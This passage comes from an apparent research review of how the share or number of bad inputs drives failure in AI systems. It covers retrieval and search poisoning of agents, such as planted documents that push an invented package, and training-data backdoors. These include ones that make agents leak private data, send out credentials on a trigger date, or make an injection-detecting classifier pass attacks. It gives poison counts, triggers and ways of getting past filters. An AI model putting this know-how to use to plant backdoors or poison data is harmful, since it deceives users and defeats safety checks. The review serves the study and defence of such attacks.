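An error counts as a failure only when it exceeds a set tolerance. Suppose an agent averages quotes for a machine part, the honest quotes are all $100, and the tolerance is $20. False quotes of $200 then cause failure once they exceed 20% of the total, and false quotes of $1,000 once they exceed about 2%. An attacker who can choose any number can cause failure with any nonzero share of false quotes, as the mean's maximum-bias curve implies.

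Averaging is a better description of a program that pools forecasts or scores than of a language model reading documents, which may pick one of the figures. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) gives an example. Asked how many neurons the human brain contains, a model answered "more than 86 billion" when given three clean passages. When given one clean and two false passages, it answered 97 billion rather than a number in between.

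| Model | Curve | Main assumptions | Telltale sign in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-hit | Steep at first, then levels off near 100% | Independent inputs, and no recovery from a capture | One bad input suffices in nearly every failure, and reading more at the same ε raises failure |
| Majority | Nearly flat, then a jump around one half | Independent sources with equal weight, and bad ones that agree | More sources at the same ε reduce failure below one half and raise it above |
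| Weighted | Depends on which inputs are bad | Fixed, unequal weights | Moving one bad input changes failure at the same ε |
| Averaging | Error proportional to ε | A numerical answer and equal weights | Doubling the distance between the false value and the truth doubles the error |

Results from only three or four doses may fit more than one of these curves, so the signs in the last column are often more informative than the fit.

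### Long tasks and cross-checking

Longer tasks bring an agent closer to the any-hit curve, because every step adds inputs and an error at any step can ruin the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the same mathematical form for ordinary failures. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length and so has a half-life. Contamination also creates a half-life, measured in inputs, which with q at 0.5 is about 138 inputs at 1% contamination, 27 at 5% and 14 at 10%.

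In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models on tasks of different lengths, without planting any errors. An exponential decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and the other eight looked more like a sudden drop. Agents rarely recovered from a first error, as the any-hit model assumes. But errors became more likely over long runs, with accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

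A longer task can also make its early steps harder. When Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked two open reasoning models for twice as many steps, their accuracy on the steps shared by both versions fell in all four experiments. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. A long task may therefore expose an agent to more bad inputs and also make it worse at catching them.

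Cross-checking pushes the curve the other way, because several bad inputs must coincide before the agent fails. With nine independent sources at 10% contamination, an agent that acts on any single false report fails in 61% of runs. Requiring two sources to agree lowers the failure rate to 23%, requiring three lowers it to 5.3%, and requiring five lowers it to 0.09%. But if the agent needs all nine to agree before it acts, one contaminated source can stop it, and at least one is contaminated in 61% of runs. Li and Hai show that the best threshold becomes stricter as wrongly accepting something becomes more harmful relative to wrongly rejecting it.

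Many long tasks combine the two effects. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent decides each step by a majority vote of nine fresh, independent sources, and one wrong step ruins the task. The failure rate is 4% at 10% contamination, 63% at 20% and 99% at 30%. The curve still starts flat and then jumps, but failure passes one half at about 18% contamination, compared with 50% for a single majority vote. Someone who measured the threshold on single questions would greatly overestimate how much contamination the agent could tolerate on a long task.

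### Where language models fit neither curve

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of false documents, testing two open-source research agents with three language models each. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 0% of reports with no false documents, 54.7% with one, 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. If each document had an independent 54.7% chance of misleading the agent, five would have misled it about 98% of the time. The results don't fit a majority vote either, because each search returned ten results by default and one false document should have had little effect.

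One possible explanation is that the agent accepts the false conclusion immediately in some tasks and never in others. If q were 1 for some tasks and 0 for the rest, additional documents would have no effect. Zhao analyses a similar problem in curves of success against task length, where a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can look exactly like a hazard that declines within each task. Running each task more than once helps to show how much the outcome depends on the task. With one false document, the agent would adopt the false conclusion in both of two runs for about 30% of tasks if every run were an independent draw with the same odds, and for about 55% if the task alone determined the outcome.

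The plateau isn't universal. The failure rate of Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, rose from 27% with one false document to 54% with three before levelling off. In *TRIS* (2026), which tests a filter against poisoned documents, the undefended system never gave the attacker's answer with one planted document per question, but did so 47% of the time with two and 66% with five. In a smaller sample with six to twenty planted documents, the rate stayed between 48% and 56%. The system retrieved 50 passages, so two were far from a majority. Perhaps the system treated the second document as corroboration of the first.

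Yigit-Sert varied how many of three passages were false and found a curve closer to a straight line. On questions GPT-4o could answer correctly from memory, it gave a wrong answer 38% of the time with no false passages, 42% with one, 46% with two and 57% with three. A majority vote would produce almost all of the increase between one and two false passages. The 38% error rate with no false passages suggests that the supposedly clean passages were often unhelpful. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the test included only 74 questions.

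Language models also seem to treat copies of a document as independent evidence. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models real web documents on contested yes-or-no questions. The models' answers matched the majority of the documents only about 70% of the time. In all four models, when every document opposed the model's initial answer, paraphrases of a single document changed that answer more often than distinct documents did. This effect was weaker when the model also received evidence for the other side.

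Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the effect of repetition from the effect of agreement. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims from a government source and social media users. Showing the same user's claim twice shifted the models' preferences by about 30 percentage points on average and made all 13 favour that claim. When the claim appeared twice, each time from a different user, the shift was 34 points. But when it appeared once, with both users named as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's claim. For models like these, the contaminated share of the text may predict failure better than the contaminated share of independent sources. Removing duplicates before the model reads them could therefore change the curve even if every false source remains.

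## Poisoned training data and whether number or share matters

A false web page may spoil one task, but poisoned training data can affect every task the model later performs. Because training sets are enormous, it matters whether failure depends on the number of bad documents or on their share. Larger training sets make attacks harder if an attacker needs a fixed share, but easier if a fixed number is enough, because the attacker then needs no more documents than before and has more places to put them.

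### How a model learns a backdoor

Most experiments on poisoned training data concern *backdoors*, behaviours that someone plants in training and that appear only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a particular phrase. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training examples. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the text in that batch more probable. Each example that pairs the trigger with the planted behaviour makes that behaviour a little more likely after the trigger. At first the normal response is still much more likely, so the backdoor almost never appears. Once the planted response becomes the more likely one, the backdoor's success rate climbs quickly. One would therefore expect the success rate to follow a threshold curve.

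Attack success on inputs with the trigger and accuracy on ordinary inputs need separate curves, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people download and attach to an existing model. Each adapter turned a model with 1.5 billion parameters into a classifier that flags attempts to hijack a language model. The backdoor made the classifier label attempts containing the trigger as harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones raised attack success from 1.7% to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7% in both cases.

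### The same number at every model size

Earlier work on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which the team measured by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is.

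The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, where a rise of 50 already means noticeably degraded text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Larger models usually train on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the poisoned share fell as the models grew:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
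|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If the share had determined success, the attack on the largest model should have needed more than twenty times as many documents as the attack on the smallest. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length. But the experiment tested only three doses, so it doesn't show that the required number is exactly constant. The threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without anyone noticing. That would still be a small change compared with the 22-fold increase in data.

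A finer-grained experiment supports the same conclusion. Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. At every share, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had already seen.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples to plant the same switch to German. In all three cases, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set, but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. For a Llama model with a backdoor that disabled its refusals, they fitted an equation to the results:

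success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Solving it for half of the maximum success gives about 15 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and 19 out of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data thus raises the required number by about a quarter. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

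### Why clean data may fail to dilute a trigger

A very simple learner shows how this can happen. Suppose it estimates how often the planted behaviour follows the trigger. It has seen k poisoned documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger and m clean documents in which something normal does. It also starts with a reluctance worth s clean examples. Its estimate is

k / (k + m + s).

The total number of documents doesn't appear in the formula. If k is 250, s is 50 and no clean document contains the trigger, the estimate is 83%, whether the learner was trained on a million documents or a billion. If one clean document in 100,000 contains the trigger, a million documents include ten of these and the estimate falls only to 81%, while a billion include 10,000 and it falls to 2.4%.

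The relevant contamination fraction is the poisoned share of the examples that contain the trigger. For a rare trigger, this share is close to 100%, however much other text is in the training data. Souly and colleagues used triggers that almost never appear in ordinary text, so their results don't imply that 250 poisoned documents could change what a model writes about a common subject, where thousands of clean documents would contradict the false ones.

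Whether number or share matters also depends on the length of training. The models in the pretraining experiments went through their data once, so they saw all 250 poisoned documents however much clean text there was. If a developer instead stopped training after a fixed number of steps, the model would see fewer poisoned examples as clean data was added, and the share would matter again. Lelle did use a fixed number of steps, 200 batches of 16 examples. With 23 poisoned examples in the training set, the model saw a poisoned example about 130 times. With twice as much clean data, the dose would be the same, but the exposure would fall by half, to about 66 times.

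Even with one pass through the data, the number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the model is trained the same way. The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the model's weights. When Souly and colleagues cut it to a sixteenth for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch also raised the number needed. The team suspects that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive adjustments to the weights, and each batch produces only one, however many poisoned examples it contains.

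### Thresholds in adapters and agents

Lelle's more detailed experiment used between 15 and 24 poisoned examples, with three training runs at each number. Average success was 31% with 15 examples, 56% with 19 and 92% with 23. Those three counts equal 2.7%, 3.5% and 4.2% of the 546 clean examples, which Lelle reports as the thresholds for a backdoor that works occasionally, about half the time and reliably. The threshold percentages apply only to this dataset. Because the clean set never changed, the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

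Other changes moved the threshold even when the data stayed the same. Five poisoned examples produced 58% attack success in a model with 7 billion parameters but had no effect on the smaller model. With 25 examples, success fell from 100% to 53% when the adapter had half the usual capacity, and to 79% with a different trigger phrase. No single percentage or number of poisoned examples can therefore describe the danger from poisoned adapters in general.

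In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents rather than classifiers. They fine-tuned models on records of completed tasks, some of which showed the agent sending a user's private data to an outside server. For a retail customer service agent with 4,000 clean records, 40 poisoned records had no effect, 80 produced a leak in 1.0% of tasks, and 100 (2.5%) produced one in 97.1%. A web-browsing agent had about 45,000 records, and its backdoor first appeared at about 225 poisoned records (0.5%) and succeeded 99.1% of the time at 454 (1%). The browsing agent needed several times as many poisoned records as the retail agent for near-certain success, but a smaller share. These results fit neither a constant number nor a constant share, though the two agents also had different tasks and triggers.

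The attack's success depended heavily on the type of trigger. With 5% of the web records poisoned, a trigger that read like natural text succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a random string of the same length succeeded 8.4% of the time. Raising the poisoned share to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%. Model size also mattered, at least among small models. With 200 poisoned retail records, the success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and above 99% for three models with 7 to 32 billion.

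If a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, a filter that removes most of them may still leave enough to create one. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a second set of web data indirectly, by planting instructions in the pages where another agent collected its records. Their most effective filter caught 69% of the 1,242 poisoned records. By their count, 372 would remain, more than the 225 at which a backdoor had first appeared.

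Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the number or share of poisoned examples matters in an agent, in *SilentCall*. Their agent runs commands on a computer, and the backdoor makes it send away the user's credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

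No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data. Successful backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. A large share is therefore not enough if the number is small. There is weaker evidence that a large number is enough when the share is small, because no run used more than 3,181 benign examples, so 750 poisoned examples always made up at least 19% of the data.

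Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped the runs by share. Installation rose from none of the runs with shares below 15% to all four with shares above 65%, but it fell in between, from 46% of runs at shares of 25–35% to 35% of runs at 35–45%. The 35–45% group has only 17 runs, so the dip could easily be chance. This grouping is poor evidence against an effect of share, since runs with a larger share usually had more poisoned examples too.

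Near the threshold, much of the outcome depends on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples differed only in their random seed, which sets things such as the order of the data. The backdoor worked on 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1% of triggered requests. The final training loss, which developers watch to see whether training is going well, was almost identical in all four runs. A threshold measured with a single run at each dose can therefore look much sharper than it is, or appear in the wrong place.

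This agent needed at least 750 examples, while the retail agent needed about 100. One plausible reason is that this agent's benign examples contained nearly the same requests as the poisoned ones and differed mainly in the date, so each one taught the model not to make the malicious call in an almost identical situation. By the earlier argument, such examples compete with the poisoned ones, unlike unrelated clean text.

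### A second threshold for behaviour without the trigger

The balance between benign and poisoned examples clearly affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 backdoors stayed within that limit. The typical agent made the malicious call on 94% of requests without the trigger when trained on 795 benign examples, and on 0.3% when trained on 3,181.

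The likely reason is that a model needs contrasting examples to learn a condition. If most of its training conversations contain the malicious call, always predicting the call is fairly accurate, and using the date improves accuracy only a little. With more benign examples, using the date helps more. So in this experiment, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the agent learned the behaviour, and their ratio to benign examples determined whether it limited the behaviour to the trigger.

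Ordinary performance can stay nearly the same between the two thresholds. Pallakonda and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples, and it made the right tool call in 88.0% of ordinary conversations, compared with 87.7% for a model trained only on benign examples. Performance can even improve, since poisoned records may also teach the task. Boisvert and colleagues trained a retail agent on data with 5% poisoned records, and its task success rose from 23% to 44%, while its backdoor worked every time.

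The poisoned share at which task performance starts to fall is less clear. In the web experiments with a random trigger, task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4% when the poisoned share rose from 5% to 25%. But with a longer random trigger, task success was 19.4% at the same 25% share. Each figure comes from only two trials, so this is weak evidence for a second threshold in task performance. The evidence for the threshold in malicious calls without the trigger comes from many more runs.

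Poisoned documents make up so little of the pretraining data that an attacker is unlikely to come near this second threshold. In a small fine-tuning set, however, a few hundred poisoned examples can easily outnumber the clean ones.

### When a larger dose has a smaller effect

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The poison was meant to make the agents issue an attacker's command when a prompt contained a trigger. When 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens were poisoned (roughly half a million short documents), the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was ordinary-looking text and on 10.5% if it was a rare string.

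The team then lowered the dose, using only the rare string and one training run per dose:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned documents (approx.) | Prompts on which the command appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The weaker trigger's success rate is thus close to zero below 0.1%. The ordinary-looking trigger was far more effective at 0.1%, and its success rate at lower shares is unknown.

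Hu and colleagues also scored success more generously than the other experiments did. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them. This is the any-hit model again, with attempts in place of inputs. A result of 92.7% could mean that the command appeared in as few as 2.9% of individual attempts, and a result of 1.4% could mean as few as 0.04%. The measure is suitable when an attacker can try many times and needs only one success, but it makes the backdoor look much more reliable than it is on a single attempt.

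Differences in the number of documents, their share of the training data or the amount of text can't explain why 2,500 documents did so little when 250 were enough for Souly and colleagues. There were ten times as many documents, and their share, 0.0005%, was about three times the share that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. The documents were shorter, but together they contained about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Increasing the number to 50,000 did no better.

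Later training is a more plausible explanation. The gibberish experiments tested the models straight after pretraining, while the command-line agents also went through fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. The last two stages did little to weaken the attack. With the rare trigger at 0.1%, it succeeded 22.5% of the time after fine-tuning, 24.2% after preference training and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning may have weakened it more, but this is hard to check because the models hadn't learned the test's conversation format before that stage.

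Results from other experiments differ on how well backdoors survive clean training. Boisvert and colleagues started with agents whose earlier training data had been 25% or 50% poisoned, and the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks didn't weaken a backdoor from 5% poisoned data either, presumably because the reward depended only on completing the task. Souly and colleagues reduced a backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30% with 100 examples that taught the opposite behaviour, answering German questions in English. In a Llama model, 100,000 examples of unrelated clean data reduced the success rate to near zero. Both the amount and the content of clean training seem to matter, and a few thousand examples unrelated to the planted behaviour may barely weaken it.

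The difficulty of the planted behaviour probably matters at least as much as later training. Gibberish is easy to produce in any context, but the command-line agent has to retain an exact command through several stages of training, then use it in a conversation format introduced after pretraining. At the same 0.1% dose and with the same later training, Hu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate with the ordinary-looking trigger was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. When they wrote the poisoned documents in another way, the rate in the largest model was only 3.2%. Neither the number of documents nor their share can explain these differences, because both were the same.

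| Planted behaviour and stage of training | Poisoned examples | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Switch to German, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | Success passed 80% |
| Wrong label, adapter | 23 | about 4% | 92% success |
| Leak of private data, fine-tuning | 100 | 2.5% | 97% success |
| Theft of credentials, fine-tuning | 750 or more | 19% or more | At least 90% success in some runs |
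| Attacker's command, pretraining and clean later training | 2,500 | 0.0005% | Appeared on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |

Across these experiments, the number of poisoned examples varies by a factor of about a hundred and their share by a factor of more than 100,000, so number is the better guide, though a rough one. Only the gibberish and German experiments varied number and share independently over a wide range, and in both, number mattered far more. The command-line experiment is consistent with this because it used 100 billion tokens throughout, so number and share fell together. It also shows that a number that works for one behaviour can't be assumed to work for another. The obvious next test would plant gibberish and a command in the same models, at the same low doses, and track both through later training.

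### How damage to clean performance grows

Contamination without a trigger, such as false or garbled text, lowers a model's general quality, and here the share matters more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different poisoned shares ε and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law,

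Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

in which the exponent a was generally not a whole number.

A fractional exponent is surprising because the simplest theory gives an exponent of 2. Training moves a model's weights towards the point where its error is lowest. Poisoning a small share ε of the data shifts this point by a distance proportional to ε. Near the original point, error rises with the square of the distance, so the added error is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the error changes smoothly with the weights and the contamination, and the clean optimum is well defined. A fractional exponent therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails.

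The exponent determines how much a developer reduces damage by reducing contamination. If the developer cuts contamination to a hundredth of its former level, damage falls 10,000-fold with an exponent of 2, 100-fold with an exponent of 1, and only 10-fold with an exponent of ½. The last case is the √ε curve from robust statistics, on which the first small amount of contamination does the most harm.

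To explain fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues solve a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The learner caps extreme values. A high cap keeps more of the useful information but also gives poisoned examples more influence, and the best compromise depends on ε. The exponent then depends on how much clean data there is for each feature that the model has to learn. Let q describe how rare extreme values are, with a smaller q meaning that they are more common. As contamination becomes very small, the exponent is

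- q / (q + 2) when the number of examples per feature stays limited;
- 2 − 2/q when there are plenty of examples for every feature.

If q is 2, these are ½ and 1, and simulations of the simplified model confirm both. When examples are scarce, a poisoned one may affect a feature that has only a few clean examples and do a lot of damage there, and ε determines only how many features are hit. When examples are plentiful, every feature gets some poisoned examples, but the clean ones dilute their effect.

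This theory is about general quality and doesn't predict whether a backdoor will work, but it suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters in some cases and their share in others. A rare trigger resembles a feature with no clean examples, so adding clean data elsewhere can't dilute the poison. For a common subject, more clean data usually means more examples that contradict the false ones, so the share matters.

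The result is less well supported for real language models than for the simplified model. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts as the cap. Their argument relies on assumptions about how models learn, which they support with measurements on a small model. The fitted exponent also changed during training and increased with model size. They caution that the power law may not hold for very small contaminated shares, and the pretraining backdoors fall in that range. A curve fitted to the general damage from a few percent of bad text therefore can't be relied on to estimate the effect of 0.0001%.

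## Poisoned documents in search and retrieval

A model learns from nearly everything in its training data, but a searching agent reads only a tiny part of the documents available to it. A false document must be selected several times before it can mislead the agent. A search engine first picks and ranks a few documents from a large collection. The agent then chooses which results to read in full, and the model writes an answer from those. The simplest systems skip the agent's choice and paste the top results into the prompt, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The share of contaminated documents can change by orders of magnitude from one step to the next.

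Ye, Su and Qian (2025) measured most of these steps in *ImportSnare*. Their system searched software documentation to help a model write code, and they planted altered documents that recommended an invented package in place of matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. The altered documents made up 0.15% of the collection but an average of 7.4 of the top ten search results, an increase in share of about 500-fold. Although about three-quarters of the ten documents it received were altered, DeepSeek-V3 used the invented package in only 27% of its answers. With the same documents, the rate was 3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 68% for GPT-4o-mini.

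Ye and colleagues also varied the share of altered documents. The attack's success rate began to rise once altered documents exceeded 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, which was 0.01% of the whole collection. The two figures differ so much because only about 0.3% of the collection mentioned matplotlib. The 3% figure is more useful because adding unrelated documents, such as cookery books, would lower the 0.01% without changing the results of a search for help with a chart. The threshold comes from one package and one model, so it may differ for others.

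### Targeted and untargeted documents

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured the ranking step on its own. For each of 300 queries on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, they added one, three or five documents that repeated the query's wording. They scored the results with nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. The figures below are for a search engine that combines word matching with similarity of meaning.

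| Planted documents | Share of the collection | Ranking quality (nDCG) | Queries with a planted document in the top ten | Queries with a relevant document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.465 | 0% | 66% |
| 1 for the query | 0.02% | 0.328 | 100% | 65% |
| 3 for the query | 0.06% | 0.232 | 100% | 59% |
| 5 for the query | 0.10% | 0.183 | 100% | 55% |
| 5 for each of the 300 queries | 22.45% | 0.138 | 100% | 41% |

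One planted document caused almost half as much damage as five. It pushed relevant documents down the list but rarely off it, so an agent that read all ten results could often still have found the evidence. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, five planted documents (0.14% of the total) cut ranking quality from 0.267 to 0.160.

The contaminated share in the last row is more than 200 times as large as in the row above, but the further damage is modest. Five documents aimed at the query had put an average of 5.0 planted documents in the top ten, and raising the total to 1,500 increased that average only to 6.3. The added 1,495 were aimed at other queries, so for any one query they were close to untargeted contamination. Stray documents did more harm on NFCorpus when the search engine relied on similarity of meaning alone, raising the average from 3.6 to 7.2.

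Sung and colleagues didn't test documents corrupted at random, but the effect on exposure can be estimated. If 0.10% of documents are wrong and the errors are unrelated to rank, a list of ten results contains at least one wrong document about 1% of the time. When the same share of documents targeted the query, they filled half of the list every time. The curves for random errors and targeted documents could therefore differ about a hundredfold at low doses, even if the model treated both kinds of document the same way.

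An attacker who can guess the general subject of a question may get much of the benefit of knowing its exact wording. On the longer SciFact queries, planted documents that contained two randomly chosen words from the query reached the top ten results for 40% of queries, and those with four words did so for 90%.

### One passage or five

Dahal and Xiong compared a model's answers with one and with five planted passages per question, since ranking quality doesn't show what a model will answer. Their main collection, HotpotQA, has 5.2 million passages. With five per question, planted passages made up only about 0.001% of the collection but took all five places in the search results for every question. The table shows how many outputs out of 100 contained the attacker's answer.

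| Collection and model | No planted passage | One per question | Five per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama (8 billion parameters) | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, Llama (70 billion) | 8 | 57 | 95 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral (7 billion) | 19 | 80 | 100 |
| Natural Questions, Llama (8 billion) | 2 | 64 | 92 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral (7 billion) | 5 | 72 | 98 |

The first passage added between 43 and 67 points, and the next four together added between 20 and 38. The larger Llama model did hardly any better than the smaller one. But these counts include responses that only mention the attacker's answer without endorsing it. Clear endorsements by the smaller Llama model on HotpotQA rose from 35 with one planted passage to 77 with five. On that measure, the four extra passages together mattered at least as much as the first, so the curve levels off more slowly than it does in the table.

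A single poisoned passage is usually enough because it states the false answer to a particular question outright. Dahal and Xiong also wrote passages meant to support a false answer only when combined with a genuine passage. These produced the false answer for 27 of 311 questions, and the model needed both passages in only seven of those 27.

One planted passage was enough in all 96 five-passage cases, but no honest passages remained in those results, so a planted passage tested on its own had no competition. The finding therefore shows that the model repeats what its only source states. The 60 outputs in the one-passage condition, where honest passages usually filled the other places, are a better estimate of how often the model follows one false passage over honest ones.

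### Dilution by honest documents

Five planted passages can do more harm than one because they give the model more chances to believe a falsehood and because they crowd out honest passages. Dahal and Xiong also ran the experiment with ten results per question instead of five, which allows a rough test of which effect matters. The five planted passages then left room for honest ones, and the attacker's answer appeared in 78 outputs instead of 96. Under the any-hit model, the honest passages would have made no difference, so at least part of the harm came from crowding out.

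With only one planted passage, going from five results to ten changed the count from 60 to 59. Halving the planted share from all of the results to half of them thus helped, while halving it from a fifth to a tenth did nothing. What the honest passages contained seems to matter more than how many there were. With one planted passage among five results, the attacker's answer appeared in

- 19 of 22 outputs when the results included none of the passages known to support the right answer;
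- 31 of 57 when they included some of them;
- 10 of 21 when they included all of them.

These groups are small, and the questions with missing evidence may have been harder anyway. But even when the model had all the right evidence, it gave the attacker's answer about half the time.

Retrieving more documents doesn't dilute the contamination if there are enough planted ones to fill the extra places. When Ye and colleagues passed 20 results to the model instead of five, the average number of altered matplotlib documents rose from 3.6 to 14.9, but their share of the results stayed near three-quarters. The attack's success rate was 34% with five results and 36% with 20. Results for other packages showed no clear trend, rising in some cases and falling in others. Here the share of altered documents predicted the model's answers better than their number did.

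Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, studied dilution across 432 combinations of search engine, model and settings. Adding a second, clean copy of the collection pushed the planted document down the ranking by an average of 1.7 places, partly because every honest document that outranked it now appeared twice. Poisoning the second copy as well moved it back up by 1.6 places, almost to where it had started, which would be expected if only the ratio of planted to honest documents mattered. Pereira and colleagues conclude that extra clean sources can also reduce the attack's effect on the final answers. However, raising the number of results retrieved from two to five increased the chance of including a planted document by about nine percentage points.

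### One false article at the top

In these experiments, the model could not choose what it read. Shah and Ozgur instead let agents search their four invented webs freely, for up to 100 rounds, and open any article they found. The prompt warned the agents that some sources were unreliable and told them to cross-check. Each agent attempted each of 587 questions ten times with the planted article and ten times without it. Shah and Ozgur had removed any question that GPT-5 could answer from memory, so the agents had to rely on what they found.

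The false article appeared only in the first search, always as the top result. One question, for example, asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million and called the correct figure a common mistake.

| Model | Correct without the planted article | Correct with it | Share of correct answers lost |
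|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

GPT-5 lost the most in percentage points, and GPT-4o lost the most relative to its starting score. The two smallest models could answer almost no questions in either condition, so their results are uninformative.

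Even without the planted article, the webs contained plausible false claims, and Shah and Ozgur had designed 43% of the sites to have low credibility. GPT-5 still got nearly two-thirds of the questions right. The planted article mattered because it contradicted the answer to the question the agent was working on and because it came first, where a single source may have a large share of the influence, as in the weighted model. Its effect on the overall share of false articles can hardly have mattered, since it was one article among thousands.

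The agents barely reacted to the conflict between sources. GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls per question without the planted article and 6.61 with it. Some runs ended after one or two calls. In the example about the fine, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and gave its figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes gave the false figure even after opening five or six articles, including truthful ones. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy collapsed, so an operator couldn't use it to pick out the answers that need checking.

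People given the same search tool did far better. On 50 questions from one of the webs, they were right 98% of the time without the planted article and 93% with it. This is good evidence that the questions were answerable, but weaker evidence about how people and agents compare, because the sample was small and participants answered each question both with and without the article, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

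The six models date from 2024 and 2025, but two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also gave more wrong answers in Xiao and Yu's experiment when the misleading document came first. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of recent agents in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They asked ten agents for shopping advice based on a collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages promoting invented brands. The number of planted pages stayed the same across three levels, but the pages became more convincing. First-level pages made bare claims, second-level pages put the claims into ordinary-looking guides and reviews, and third-level pages added apparent support such as ratings and certificates.

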